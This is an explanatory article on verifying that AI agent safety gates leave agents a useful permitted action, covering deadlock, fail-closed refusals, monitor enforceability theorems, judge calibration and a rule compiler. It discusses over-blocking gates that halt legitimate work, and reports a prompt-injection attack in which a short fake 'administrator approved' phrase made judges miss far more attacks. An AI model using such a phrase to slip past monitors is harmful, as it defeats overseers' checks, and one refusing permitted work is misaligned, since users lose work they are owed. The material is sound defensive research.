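# Proving that an AI agent's safety rules always leave it a permitted action

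## Safety, progress and what it means to have no permitted action

A tool-using AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling other software. It may read files, send messages, change records or issue refunds, and some of these calls are irreversible. Developers therefore often place a gate between the model and its tools. A gate is software that checks each proposed action before it runs and allows or refuses it. All the rules a gate enforces make up its policy set. Papers also call a gate a guardrail, monitor or policy runtime.

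Whether a gate should allow a call usually depends on more than the call itself. *LEANGUARD* (2026), which describes a gate written in the proof language Lean 4, lists four other factors: the state of the records behind the tools, the agent's earlier actions, what the user has seen and any prior authorization. It therefore treats gating as control over transitions from one state to the next. In this view, a policy set determines which moves the agent has left as well as keeping it out of bad states. Rules that are each sensible can together remove every move that would finish the task. A person who is watching can grant an exception or do the missing step by hand, but an unattended agent is stuck. The methods for ruling this out in advance come from the study of concurrent programs and from control engineering, and are decades older than language models.

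### A file-cleaning agent

Take an agent whose task is to remove old log files from a server. Its policy set has two rules:

- The agent may delete a file only after backing it up.
- The agent may make a backup only when the disk has room, which on a full disk means only after freeing space.

Deleting old files is the agent's only way to free space. If the disk fills up before the agent has made its backup, the gate blocks the deletion because there is no backup, and it blocks the backup because there is no room.

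Four of the system's states matter here. In all four, the agent may also take the idle action, which means doing nothing or answering only with a refusal.

| State | Disk | Backup | Old files | Useful actions the gate permits | Events the gate cannot refuse |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | has room | none | present | back up (leads to B) | other programs fill the disk (leads to C) |
| B | either | made | present | delete (leads to D) | none that matter |
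| C | full | none | present | none | an administrator frees space (leads to A) |
| D | either | made | gone | none needed | none that matter |

State C has no useful move. The last two columns separate controllable events, which the gate can refuse, from uncontrollable ones. A tool call is controllable, while uncontrollable events include a tool's result, another program's activity or a person's decision. A developer who tests the agent on a quiet server sees the run A, B, D, which never reaches C, and so has no reason to suspect a problem.

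A check for contradictory rules would not find the problem either. *VEPA* (2026), which describes a gate whose rules change during deployment, counts two rules as conflicting if they give opposite decisions on at least one common event. The backup rule and the deletion rule have no event in common, and each only refuses, so they do not conflict under this definition. The problem comes from how the states connect, so finding it requires examining the graph of states.

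A proof about such a graph holds for the real agent only as far as the graph models the agent accurately. Translating written requirements into a formal model is also error-prone. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, reports that on one benchmark only 24.8 to 34.2 percent of language models' translations from plain language into a formal planning language kept the meaning.

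### Safety and liveness

In *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs*, Lamport (1977) distinguished two kinds of property one might want to prove about a program. A safety property states that something will not happen, and a liveness property states that something must happen. In a later retrospective, Lamport described safety as what a program is allowed to do and liveness as what it must eventually do.

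The 1977 paper's running example resembles the file-cleaning agent. One process puts messages into a buffer with room for *b* of them, and another takes messages out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and *b*. The liveness property is that the two processes never stop sending and receiving, so the count of messages handled grows without limit. Two processes that never do anything satisfy the safety property. To prove the liveness property, Lamport had to assume that neither process freezes forever, which the safety proof did not require. Proofs that something will happen nearly always need a similar assumption about which processes keep running.

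Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, gave the formal definitions that are now standard. They treat a run as an infinite sequence of states σ, in which a program that has stopped repeats its last state, and a property as a set *P* of runs. Write σᵢ for the first *i* states of σ, α for any finite beginning of a run and β for any infinite continuation. Then:

- *P* is a safety property if every σ outside *P* has some *i* such that σᵢβ is outside *P* for every β. The violation occurs at an identifiable point, and nothing that happens later can mend it.
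- *P* is a liveness property if for every α there is some β such that αβ is in *P*. Whatever has happened so far, the good thing can still come.

"No deletion without a backup" is a safety property because the forbidden deletion is the step that violates it. "The old files are eventually deleted" is a liveness property because the agent might still delete them after a million idle steps. Alpern and Schneider also proved that every property is the intersection of a safety property and a liveness property, so a full specification of the agent splits into these two parts, though one may be trivial.

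A gate sees only a finite beginning of a run, so it can catch a safety violation at the step where it would occur but can never observe a liveness violation. *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?* (2026) concludes that a gate which only refuses can prevent a wrong action but cannot force a right one.

### Deadlock and livelock

A deadlock is a state that a system cannot leave. In the textbook case, several processes each wait for another to release a resource. The file-cleaning agent is a single process, but its actions depend on one another in the same circular way. The backup needs space that the deletion would free, and the deletion can't happen until the backup is done.

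In a livelock, the state keeps changing but the task gets no closer to completion. Suppose the gate also lets the agent move log files between two folders on the same disk. Moving files frees no space and requires no backup, so in state C the agent can move the old logs back and forth indefinitely. Livelock is harder to notice in operation than deadlock, because a deadlocked agent's log shows refusals, while a livelocked agent's log may contain only permitted, successful calls.

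### Four guarantees of progress

"The agent can always make progress" may mean any of four things. Computation tree logic (CTL), a notation for claims about branching futures, helps distinguish them. A means "on every run from here" and E means "on at least one run from here". G means "in every state along the run", F means "in some state along the run" and X means "in the next state". So a formula that begins with AG is about every state the system can reach.

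The table lists the guarantees from weakest to strongest. The label *done* marks the acceptable end states, which the agent does not leave again.

| Guarantee | Requirement | Formula | Small system |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deadlock-free | In every reachable state the gate permits at least one action | AG EX true | Meets it, fails the next: state C with no administrator, where the agent may only idle |
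| Useful-move | In every unfinished reachable state the gate permits an action other than idling | AG (done ∨ EX useful) | Meets it, fails the next: state C with no administrator, where the agent may move files between folders |
| Nonblocking | From every reachable state some permitted sequence of events leads to an acceptable end state | AG EF done | Meets it, fails the next: a disk that always has room, where the agent may back up and delete but may also move files to and fro for ever |
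| Guaranteed completion | Every permitted run reaches an acceptable end state, given stated fairness assumptions | AF done, over fair runs only | Meets all four: a disk with reserved room, where the only useful moves are to back up and then to delete |

CTL describes states, but idling is a transition, so the useful-move formula needs transition labels to be moved onto states. *Progress, Justness and Fairness* (van Glabbeek and Höfner, 2018) describes the usual way to do this, which is to copy each state once for every transition that enters it and put the transition's label on the copy. *Useful* then marks the states that the agent has just entered by doing something other than idling.

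Nonblocking means that a system can always reach completion, while guaranteed completion means that it will. *A Supervisory Control Algorithm Based on Property-Directed Reachability* (2017) makes this distinction for control systems, where the stronger requirement, to keep returning to an acceptable state, implies the weaker one. A supervisor is a gate that engineers compute from a model of the system, usually to guarantee nonblocking.

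The ranking has one exception. With an administrator on call, the original file-cleaning agent is nonblocking because C leads back to A, but in C the agent has no useful move and can only wait. Nonblocking implies useful-move only if the agent's own actions are the way out of every unfinished state. Tool results cause little difficulty because a call and its result can be treated as a single step, but waiting for a person is harder to treat that way.

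Many verification tools use linear temporal logic (LTL), which cannot express nonblocking because its formulas are evaluated on one run at a time. *Reactive Synthesis* (2018) gives "there is always a way to reach the reset state" as an important property that LTL cannot express. For example, a system in which an agent can always choose between waiting and finishing is nonblocking, but it stops being nonblocking if the option to finish is removed. Every run of the smaller system is also a run of the larger one, so any LTL formula that holds for the larger system also holds for the smaller one. AG EF done holds for the larger system but not the smaller one, so no LTL formula is equivalent to it.

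Guaranteed completion depends on fairness assumptions, which exclude runs where something that keeps being possible never occurs. Under weak fairness, an action that stays available from some point on must eventually occur. Under strong fairness, an action must eventually occur if it is available infinitely often, even with interruptions. Suppose the backup tool works only on the first of the two folders, and an agent moves its files back and forth forever. The backup is then available at every other step, so weak fairness allows this run but strong fairness excludes it. Van Glabbeek and Höfner proved that in a system with finitely many states, assuming strong fairness for every transition, all runs reach the goal exactly when the goal is reachable from every reachable state. Nonblocking is then equivalent to guaranteed completion. This is because an endless run must visit some state infinitely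 often, so by fairness it eventually takes the step from that state that leads closer to the goal, and the same reasoning applies from there. For a system with infinitely many states, the theorem also requires every endless run that avoids the goal to contain a loop. If a language-model agent's state includes its transcript, which grows at every step, no state ever recurs, and the agent can fail forever in a new way each time without violating strong fairness.

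### Why "some action is always permitted" promises little

The deadlock-free guarantee is a safety property, although people often call it a liveness property. It is an invariant, because it requires every reachable state to have some permitted action, and Alpern and Schneider list freedom from deadlock among their examples of safety. The habit of calling it liveness goes back to Lamport, who proved the absence of deadlock in the buffer example in his section on liveness. His proof establishes the stronger claim that messages keep flowing. Checking the invariant requires no fairness assumption, and a failure comes with a finite path to the offending state, which a developer can read.

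This guarantee is often trivial. If the gate always permits the idle action, AG EX true holds for every policy set, including one that refuses every tool call. Most gates do always permit it, because they cannot stop a language model from answering "I can't do that".

A modelling convention can also make the formula true. Van Glabbeek and Höfner point out that CTL normally disallows states with no outgoing transition. If a modeller meets this requirement by giving each stuck state a loop back to itself, the formula can no longer detect deadlock. Repeating a stopped program's last state has a similar effect, because finished runs and stuck runs then look the same unless a label such as *done* separates them. A claim that an agent is "deadlock-free" is therefore of little use until one knows whether idling counted as an action. An agent that has work to finish should satisfy at least useful-move,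 though the folder-moving example shows that it can do so and still never finish.

### Failing closed

A gate fails closed if it refuses any action it cannot confirm is permitted, including when evidence is missing, a check times out or the checker crashes. *LEANGUARD* works this way, admitting a call only if the policy allows it on trusted evidence.

If every rule in the policy set has the form "never do X unless Y", failing closed secures safety, because refusing an action cannot violate a rule that only forbids actions. A gate that refuses everything would satisfy the whole set. This does not hold for every safety property in the formal sense. "Isolate an infected machine within ten minutes" is also a safety property, because a violation can be observed once the ten minutes have passed, but a refusal can cause that violation.

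When a gate that fails closed cannot check a condition, it refuses the action, which removes a transition and can stop the agent from making progress. In state B, the file-cleaning agent has its backup and may delete. If the storage service that holds the backup stops responding, the gate cannot confirm that the backup exists, so it refuses the deletion. B then becomes a second stuck state, which is not in the table. The policy in force is now stricter than the written one, and a nonblocking proof for the written rules does not cover it. For a proof that does, the modeller has to include an inconclusive check as an uncontrollable event and check what the agent can do afterwards. In *LEANGUARD*, the model can recover from a refusal by using the gate's feedback to correct its call, or the Lean program can repair the call and supply a proof. These methods help an agent that has made a poor choice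 among several calls, but in state C there is no useful call to switch to.

Dantas and colleagues use the safe success rate, the share of tasks that an agent completes correctly and without violating the safety property. In one study of agents that handle transactions, blocking 94 percent of unsafe actions still left fewer than 5 percent of tasks both safe and correct in most settings. According to the review, this happened because the agents found other unsafe routes, so the figure does not measure how often agents ran out of permitted moves. It also comes from a single study that nobody has yet replicated. Still, it is a reason not to treat a high blocking rate as evidence that an agent completes its tasks.

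### Runs with nobody present

In an unattended run, nobody is available to approve actions, answer questions or take over. The file-cleaning agent's nonblocking proof relies on an administrator freeing space in state C, so it holds during office hours but does not cover a night when nobody checks the server.

A guarantee for an unattended run requires first removing from the model every transition that needs a person, then recomputing which states are reachable, and only then checking the formula. The removed transitions include approvals, answers to the agent's questions and manual repairs. *CaMeLoT* (2026) gives a typical rule from a security operations centre: isolating a machine from the network requires approval from the incident response team. If the team is absent, isolation is unavailable, not just delayed. *What Can Be Enforced?* (2026) describes guardrails that block, rewrite or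 escalate a proposed action, and escalating to an absent person amounts to blocking the action. Decisions made before the run can stay in the model because they are part of the starting state.

Removing transitions from a model can't break a safety rule, such as no deletion without a backup, because it creates no new sequences of actions. But it can break a progress claim, which says that something remains possible. So if a team has proved both "nothing forbidden happens" and "completion is always possible" for a supervised agent, and then removes the supervision, it can keep the first result but has to prove the second again. In the example, completion is no longer always possible, because removing the administrator's transition leaves no transition out of C.

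An absent approver has to be removed from the model, because assuming fairness, meaning that a request left open long enough will get an answer, would hide the absence. Van Glabbeek and Höfner warn against this kind of reasoning with an example in which Bob keeps telephoning Alice, who can either pick up or do something else, such as eat an apple. Under every standard fairness assumption in their classification, Alice eventually answers, but in reality she may have broken up with Bob and may never answer. They accept such assumptions in special cases, such as checking the logic of a protocol that resends messages over an unreliable channel. An absent approver is different because, by hypothesis, no number of attempts will succeed. The approver also has to be removed when the check doesn't assume fairness, since AG EF done stays true for as long as the administrator's transition remains in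 the graph.

With the human transitions gone, a designer can repair the file-cleaning agent by reserving disk space for backups, which makes C unreachable. Another repair is to add a fallback, an action or end state approved in advance for when normal work cannot continue, such as stopping and leaving a report. If stopping counts as an acceptable end, C is no longer a blocked state, but AG EF *done* becomes easy to satisfy. If the gate permits a stop from every state and *done* includes having stopped, the formula holds even for a policy set that refuses every backup and every deletion, just as AG EX true holds trivially for an agent that may always idle. The proof is informative only if the designer gives completed work and fallback stops separate labels and also checks from which states the agent can still delete the files.

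## An email and payments assistant: what a gate that can only refuse can guarantee

*What Can Be Enforced?*, by Shawn Ray of Carnegie Mellon University, takes as its running example an assistant that acts for one user through two tools. One tool sends email and the other transfers money. The policy set has three rules:

- The assistant never emails personal data to a recipient who is not on an approved list.
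- It never transfers more than a fixed cap to any one recipient in a day.
- After the user revokes access, it sends nothing further.

Software can check the cap and the revocation exactly, given a trusted clock and a record of past actions. Checking whether an email contains personal data requires interpreting its meaning, which only a fallible judge, such as another language model, can do. Ray treats the two kinds of rule separately because a gate can give a strict guarantee for the first but only a statistical one for the second.

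All three rules are prohibitions. A bank might also want a duty, such as a rule that a confirmation eventually follows every payment. The older theory of program monitors explains why such a rule is hard for a gate to enforce.

### Monitors that halt a program

Schneider, in *Enforceable Security Policies* (2000), studied monitors that watch a program's steps and terminate it when it is about to break a policy. Firewalls and most access controls in operating systems work this way. Such a monitor knows what the program has done so far, but not what it will do next or what it might have done instead. Schneider derived three constraints from this:

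- The monitor has to judge each run by itself, so the policy cannot depend on comparing one run with others.
- The monitor cannot let a violation pass in the hope that later steps will mend it, because the program may stop before it reaches them.
- If the monitor rejects a run, it does so after finitely many steps.

Any policy that meets these constraints is a safety property, so a halting monitor can enforce only safety properties. In one of Schneider's examples, which resembles the payments assistant, a monitor can prevent a seller who has taken a customer's money from doing anything except serving that customer, but it cannot ensure that the service happens, because the seller may take the money and then do nothing.

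A monitor for a stricter policy also enforces every looser one, since ruling out more runs never violates a safety property. Several monitors running together enforce all their policies. Developers can therefore add rules one at a time without weakening the safety that earlier rules secured, but each new rule may keep the agent from making progress. Schneider acknowledged this drawback of overly strict policies and gave the extreme case, a policy that permits no runs at all.

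The monitor also cannot enforce some safety properties, such as a rule against denying a user some resource for more than a set number of seconds. It cannot stop the clock, so halting the program does not prevent a violation. If the rule counts the program's steps instead of seconds, the monitor can enforce it by halting the program in time, although the user still goes without the resource. Basin and colleagues (2012) later refined Schneider's setting, and Ray credits their work with separating actions that a monitor can control from those it can only observe, which is the same distinction as between controllable and uncontrollable events.

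Agent gates usually refuse an action and let the agent try another, instead of terminating the agent. Schneider considered this response too. It fails when a run can reach a point where the policy forbids every further step, as it can under the step-counting rule. A monitor that must always let the program continue can therefore enforce fewer policies than one that may halt it.

### Holding actions back

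In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) asked what a monitor gains from being able to do more than halt a program. They required the monitor to be sound, letting out only runs that obey the policy, and transparent, preserving the meaning of runs that already obey it. Transparency rules out a monitor that blocks everything.

Their stricter form of transparency requires a monitor to output every compliant run unchanged. Under it, monitors that can only accept an action or halt can enforce exactly the decidable safety properties that the empty run satisfies. This excludes only one decidable safety property, the policy that every run violates, including the run in which nothing happens. No sound monitor can enforce that policy because any output would violate it.

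An edit automaton is a stronger monitor that can suppress the program's actions and insert its own. It can report success to the program while holding the action in a buffer, then release the buffer once the whole sequence is valid, similar to how databases handle transactions. This lets edit automata enforce any decidable *infinite renewal property* that the empty run satisfies. Under such a property, an infinite run is valid exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings are valid.

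"Every payment is eventually followed by a confirmation" is a renewal property but not a safety property. When the assistant attempts a payment, the edit automaton holds it in a buffer until the assistant confirms, then releases the payment and the confirmation together. If the assistant never confirms, the payment stays in the buffer and the rule still holds. So even this stronger monitor only prevents unfinished work from taking effect and does not make the assistant finish it.

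The method fails if transactions overlap without end. Ligatti and colleagues give the example of a program that must eventually close every resource it opens, but always opens the next one before closing the last. The same problem arises with payments that each need their own confirmation. If the assistant always makes the next payment before confirming the last, every payment is eventually confirmed, but there is always one still waiting, so the automaton can never safely empty the buffer. Memory is another obstacle. *Developing Theoretical Foundations for Runtime Enforcement*, a 2018 overview of the field, reports that some properties enforceable in theory with unbounded automata would need an infeasible amount of memory in practice.

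For an agent with tools, the more serious difficulty is that many actions only work if they really happen. Ligatti and colleagues point out that a monitor cannot pretend to send an email, wait for the reply and then decide whether to really send it. Suppose the assistant's confirmation has to quote the bank's receipt number. The automaton holds the payment until the confirmation arrives, but the assistant cannot write the confirmation without the receipt, and the bank issues a receipt only after the payment. The file-cleaning agent was stuck in the same circular wait, but here the monitor has created it.

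### Why irreversible actions leave only safety

The gate in *What Can Be Enforced?* decides on each proposed action before it takes effect, using the effects so far, the action itself and the answers to any questions of meaning. It can allow the action, replace it with another or block it, which puts the idle action in its place, but it cannot hold the action back for later.

Ray's first theorem assumes that all the answers the gate receives are correct. It imposes two conditions, close to those of Ligatti and colleagues:

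- Soundness: whatever the agent proposes, the actions that take effect never violate the policy at any point.
- Transparency: if the sequence of proposals complies with the policy, the gate passes every action unchanged and at once.

If at least one run complies with a policy, a gate can meet both conditions for that policy exactly when the policy is a safety property and the gate's machinery can recognise which finite histories are still good (Theorem 1). That machinery is a finite set of control states, some data registers, and counters. For gates that can run any program, the second requirement becomes that an algorithm can decide whether a history is good.

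Building a gate for such a policy is straightforward. The gate runs the recogniser alongside the agent and refuses any action that would take it into a bad state. The payment rule shows why no gate can do more:

1. The assistant proposes a payment, and the gate must decide now.
2. The assistant may go on to confirm. That sequence complies with the rule, so a transparent gate has to allow the payment.
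3. The assistant may instead never confirm. The gate has exactly the same information as before, so it makes the same decision and allows the payment.
4. The money has gone, no confirmation follows and the gate cannot retract the payment. The gate is not sound.

Refusing the payment would restore soundness but break transparency, because the gate would also refuse it when the assistant was about to confirm. Replacing the payment does not help either, because a different action would alter a compliant run and an equivalent payment leads back to the first step. Ray also shows that having the gate decide at random does not help.

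The general proof has the same structure. If a policy is not a safety property, some infinite run violates it even though every finite beginning of that run is also the beginning of a compliant run. A transparent gate must therefore allow each action, so it lets the whole violating run through.

The argument depends on the gate having no information about the future, but a system that checks a plan before running it has some. *Soteria* (2026), which describes such a system, uses a benchmark rule that an agent must read a file back after writing it. A gate can block a write, but it cannot ensure that the agent later reads the file. Before running a plan, Soteria verifies that the read occurs on every path that ends successfully. This requires the agent to commit to a plan, and in conversational tasks Soteria has to generate a new one at every turn.

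### What the idle action leaves out

In Ray's model the idle action has no external effect, and the test for violations deletes idle actions from the record before examining it. A history that was good before a refusal is therefore still good afterwards, so refusing is always safe. This solves Schneider's problem of runs that no permitted step can extend, because the gate can always extend them with an idle action.

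Ray notes that the abstraction ignores the delay a block causes, whether the agent notices the block, changes to the agent's memory, retries, and side effects on counters. The model also leaves out unfinished tasks. Its definition of a safe run explicitly covers the case where the gate blocks everything from some point on.

Suppose the assistant has paid a supplier and the user revokes access before it can email the confirmation. The third rule now permanently forbids that email, so the payment remains unconfirmed even though the gate has been sound and transparent throughout. If the user is present, they can restore access or call the supplier, but in an unattended run the task stays half done. Theorem 1 doesn't require anyone to be present, so its safety guarantee still holds in that case. Its treatment of escalation is weaker, because Ray models a human reviewer as an oracle that always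 returns a safe action and makes no claim about a reviewer who errs.

The theorem does guarantee some limited progress. A history counts as good only if some infinite compliant run extends it, and the proof considers runs in which every action has an effect. A gate that recognises good histories exactly will therefore refuse an action that leads to a point where the policy forbids every further effect. But the compliant continuation may be useless, such as an endless series of tiny transfers to new recipients, if the policy allows them. The model also assumes that tools never fail, so the guarantee does not cover a bank's server going down.

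### Whether a rule set ever forbids anything

Before deploying a policy set, a developer might want software to check whether the rules ever forbid anything, since a rule that can never fire is probably an error. Ray calls a policy nontrivial if it rules out at least one finite sequence of actions. For rules compiled into an automaton, this means some sequence of actions reaches a bad state.

Ray proves that no algorithm can answer this question for every rule set that may use two counters, where the rules can raise, lower and test each counter for zero. The proof uses Minsky machines, which are simple programs with two such counters that can carry out any computation. No algorithm can decide whether an arbitrary Minsky machine halts. Ray turns the machine into a rule set with one state for each line of the program, and each time the agent takes an action called "tick", the rule set executes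 one line. The halting line is the bad state, so the rules forbid something exactly when the machine halts. A second action, "safe", leads from every line except the halting one to a state where everything is allowed, so the policy always has compliant runs. A gate can still enforce the policy, because it only has to execute one line at a time, but no algorithm can determine in advance, for every such rule set, whether the gate will ever refuse.

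Caps and revocations avoid this problem. For them the question is in PSPACE, which means that an algorithm can answer it with an amount of memory that grows only polynomially with the size of the rules, though it may take exponential time. Several restrictions make this possible:

- The counters only go up. Under a cap of 500, totals of 501 and 5 million are equivalent, because both exceed the cap and neither can fall back below it. The analysis can treat all values above the cap as one, which leaves finitely many.
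- Each pair of recipient and day has its own counter, and no rule compares one pair with another. If a sequence breaks the cap, the transfers to one recipient on one day break it by themselves. The analysis therefore has to follow only one pair, even if the assistant pays thousands of people.
- Each test compares one counter, or a counter plus the proposed amount, with a constant. If rules could compare two counters with each other, the difference between them could go both up and down, and the undecidability could return.

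Each day starts a new counter, so no counter has to be reset to zero. Revocation needs only a flag that changes once. Account balances, however, rise and fall, and Ray's algorithm doesn't cover a rule set that tracks two of them and tests each for zero.

Every counter on a real computer has a maximum size, so the question is decidable in principle, but the search may be enormous. *Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) reaches a similar result for whole agents. If an agent's tools, context and stored values have fixed limits, its safety is decidable, but no procedure that only runs the agent can do better than simulating it.

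Nontriviality requires only that the rules forbid at least one history, whereas useful-move requires every unfinished state to have a permitted action other than idling. A policy set that refuses all emails and transfers is nontrivial, but it leaves the assistant with no useful move. A trivial policy set never blocks the assistant, because it forbids nothing. A tool's report that a policy is nontrivial is therefore no evidence about whether an agent can get stuck under it.

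A small change to Ray's construction shows that useful-move is also undecidable. The change removes the "safe" action and permits "tick" on every line except the halting one, where only idling is permitted. Every reachable state then has a useful move exactly when the machine never halts, which no algorithm can decide in general.

The PSPACE proof does not carry over so easily. It can examine each rule separately because breaking any one rule is a violation. But an agent usually gets stuck because several rules together block all its routes, as the backup and deletion rules did for the file-cleaning agent, so a check has to consider the rules jointly. It also has to follow more than one recipient if the task involves several. Limiting the counters would still help, but Ray does not address this question.

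### A judge that makes mistakes

For the rule about personal data, a judge gives each proposed email a risk score between 0 and 1, and the gate blocks the email if the score reaches a threshold. The miss rate is the share of violations the gate allows, and the false-block rate is the share of compliant actions it blocks. Lowering the threshold reduces misses and increases false blocks.

Ray applies the Neyman–Pearson lemma to show that for any given information there is a best possible trade-off between the two errors. No wrapper or combination of judges can do better with the same information. Better information can improve the trade-off if the judge uses it well.

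The developer still has to choose a threshold, and for this Ray uses conformal risk control, a statistical method that assumes nothing about how the scores are distributed. Suppose a run has *H* steps and the developer will accept a probability δ that it contains an undetected violation. The developer collects *n* known violations, has the judge score them and calculates *k* = (*n* + 1)δ/*H*, rounded down. The threshold is the *k*-th smallest score. On average over calibration samples and runs, the share of unsafe runs is at most δ, provided the violations the agent proposes in use are statistically interchangeable with the collected ones.

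If *k* is 0, there is no such score, and the procedure sets the threshold so low that the gate blocks everything. The certificate is still valid, because such a gate lets no violations through. To avoid this with a 5 percent target, the developer needs at least 19 known violations for a single step and at least 399 for a run of 20 steps. Calibrating on whole runs removes the factor *H* but requires whole runs to be interchangeable.

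More examples do not help if the judge is poor. On a set of 60 hand-written tool calls, three judges all kept their average miss rates below the 10 percent target, but they differed in how many compliant actions they blocked. The judge with 7 billion parameters blocked 3 percent, the one with 3 billion blocked 58 percent, and the one with half a billion blocked them all. Ray calls a certificate vacuous when the gate blocks everything. A system that does no work can satisfy such a certificate, just as it can satisfy a deadlock-free guarantee if the agent is always allowed to idle.

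An attacker who can alter the text the judge reads weakens the certificate further. If the alterations can raise the miss rate by at most η at each step, the bound on unsafe runs rises from δ to δ + *H*η.

The calculations so far also leave out how the agent reacts to a refusal. Ray illustrates this with two imaginary systems, A and B, that behave identically without a gate and whose judge gives every proposal the same score. The first proposal is a violation with probability *q*. If the gate blocks it, A continues safely, while B makes a second proposal that is a violation with probability *p*. To rule out any violation, the gate must block the first proposal in both systems and the second proposal in B. The expected number of wrongly blocked actions is therefore 1 − *q* in A and (1 − *q*) + (1 − *p*) in B. A developer cannot tell the two systems apart from logs of ungated runs, however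 many there are, and so cannot calculate from such logs how much useful work a gate will prevent.

If the agent's reactions are known and the model is finite, linear programming finds the best gate. In a two-step example where at most 5 percent of runs may be unsafe, the best gate that uses the whole history wrongly blocks an average of 0.551 actions per run. The average is 0.863 for a gate that uses only the current score and step number, and 1.137 for one with a fixed threshold. Using earlier refusals helps considerably here because the score of the blocked proposal indicates how risky the retry is.

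### What happened when gates ran

Most of Ray's experiments use AgentDojo, a benchmark in which attackers hide instructions in the data an agent reads while it performs tasks such as banking and office work. In a test without a running agent, 23 judges scored the text of 97 user tasks and 35 attack goals. The probability that a judge scored a random attack goal above a random user task ranged from 0.660 to 0.858, and larger models were not consistently better. With a 5 percent target, calibration made all 23 judges block everything, because it used only half of the 35 attacks, which is too small a sample. With a 10 percent target, the judge Gemma-2-9B missed 1 percent of attacks but blocked 78 percent of legitimate tasks.

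Ray also added a 16-token phrase to the attack goals, and the phrase claimed that an administrator had already approved them. At a fixed threshold, this raised the miss rate of 8 of the 11 judges by 20 to 60 percentage points. Gemma-2-9B went from missing 23 percent of attacks to missing 80 percent. The exact checks for the transfer cap and revocation do not use a judge, so such a phrase has no effect on them.

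For the tests with a running agent, Ray used a small open model with 7 billion parameters and put a gate in front of its tools. Each row of the table covers 949 runs under attack.

| Gate | Calls blocked | Runs in which the attack succeeded | Runs in which the agent completed the user's task |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 45 (4.7%) | 25.4% |
| 7-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.7 | 12% | 30 (3.2%) | 24.3% |
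| 3-billion-parameter judge, threshold 0.5 | 78% | 4 (0.4%) | 18.0% |

The stricter gate prevented nearly all the attacks by blocking most of the agent's calls. The lighter gate's effect was not statistically significant across the benchmark. The drawback of strictness was clearest in the office tasks, where no attack succeeded even without a gate. The stricter gate blocked 85 percent of calls there, and task completion fell from 26.4 to 16.3 percent.

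Ray then repeated 389 of the attack scenarios with and without each gate. With the stricter gate, 34 attacks succeeded only when the gate was absent, but 5 succeeded only when it was present, because a refusal had led the agent to act differently. For the lighter gate, the counts were 29 and 22. The agent was weak, failing three quarters of its tasks without any gate, so these results are weak evidence of how often a stronger one would find another route. They also do not show how often the agent failed because it had no useful permitted action left rather than for some other reason.

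Refusing an action can help an agent complete its task. *Reason Less, Verify More* (2026) found that a gate with exact rules improved both safety and task success on a benchmark that scores the final state of the records. The gate blocked actions that would have silently corrupted those records and made the task impossible to complete.

Zhang, Kweon and Han, in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, measured the effect of refusal separately from the effect of good instructions. Their 235-billion-parameter agent carried out simulated procurement projects in which some steps depended on others. Without per-turn reasoning, it completed 38 percent of the projects without error from the conversation alone. The rate rose to 84 percent when software supplied what the project's state implied at each turn, and to 98 percent when a gate also refused actions that violated that state.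 On an airline customer-service benchmark, their gate raised the same agent's success rate from 39 to 54 percent but made no difference to a smaller agent that rarely broke the rules. On another benchmark, where the gate had to infer from free text whether an action was due, enforcing its decisions made the smaller agent do worse than it did with no help.

In the procurement projects, the gate could prevent all repeated and cancelled steps, and it could prevent premature steps to the extent that its model of the project was correct. Other errors were still possible. For example, the agent could fail to take a step it should have taken, and the gate could not correct this because it could only refuse actions.

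## A customer-service agent blocked from its own login step: finding deadlocks in written rules

Companies usually write customer-service rules in prose for staff to read. A gate needs them as code, and some developers now use a language model to translate them. *NOMOS* (Yu, Kim and Choi, 2026) describes a compiler that does this and reports the errors in the rules it first produced.

In one case, an online shop's policy required the agent to authenticate each customer at the start of the conversation. The language model turned this sentence into a rule that blocked every tool until the agent had authenticated the customer. But the agent authenticates customers with one of two lookup tools, which search by email address or by name and zip code. The rule blocked both lookups until one of them had succeeded, so the agent could never use any tool.

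A human employee would understand that the sentence does not apply to the login step itself, but a gate enforces the rule as written. The agent was trivially deadlock-free because it could still talk to the customer, but it had no useful action from the first state onwards.

### How the compiler works

Each NOMOS rule has a condition, the tools it guards, and the policy sentence it came from. A *forbidden* rule blocks its tools while the condition holds, and a *precondition* blocks them until the condition holds. When a fact is missing, a precondition fails closed by continuing to block its tools, but a forbidden rule lets the call through. The gate takes its facts from tool results and the customer's own messages, so the agent cannot unlock a tool by claiming that the customer agreed.

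The compiler has four passes:

1. *Parse* splits the policy document into clauses.
2. *Extract* has a language model propose rules for each clause. The model must pick conditions from a fixed list, and software then works out whether the rule forbids or requires. When the model was free to choose, it sometimes got this backwards and blocked the permitted case. The pass runs five times, and a later vote keeps only what most runs agree on.
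3. *Resolve* checks each candidate rule and repairs or rejects the faulty ones.
4. *Materialize* writes out the surviving rules, with a log of every repair and rejection.

Only the second pass uses a language model. The third uses the list of tools and two tables that a person prepares in advance. For each condition, one table lists the tools that can clear it, meaning they can make the rule stop blocking. The other lists the tool-call arguments that the condition depends on.

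### The static checks

The self-blocking check deals with the login problem. Suppose a rule with condition *c* guards the set of tools *T*, and *E*(*c*) is the set of tools that can clear *c*. The check replaces *T* with *T* \ *E*(*c*), so the rule no longer blocks the tools that can clear its own condition. For the login rule, *E*(*c*) contains the two lookup tools. The repaired rule still blocks ten other tools, including those that cancel orders and show order details, until the agent has authenticated the customer.

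Four other checks look for different faults:

- **Unsatisfiable conditions.** The compiler rejects a rule if its condition needs a tool that the agent does not have. For example, the language model proposed an authentication condition for an airline agent that had no authentication tool.
- **Argument mismatch.** A condition may read an argument that the guarded tool does not take, as when the model applied a clause about insurance to the tool that changes flights. The compiler removes that tool from the rule.
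- **Overreach onto read-only tools.** Rules that require the customer's confirmation should guard only tools that change records. Some airline candidates also guarded eight lookup and calculation tools, so the agent would have needed approval to check a flight's status.
- **Unscoped wildcards.** The compiler rejects a rule that guards "all tools" if it cannot narrow the rule to particular ones. It exempts conditions that apply everywhere, such as authentication.

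Yu and colleagues tested the compiler on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a benchmark of simulated customer-service conversations.

| Outcome | Airline | Retail |
|---|---|---|
| Candidate rules from five extraction runs | 79 | 53 |
| Self-blocking | 0 | 4 |
| Unsatisfiable condition | 5 | 0 |
| Argument mismatch | 8 | 1 |
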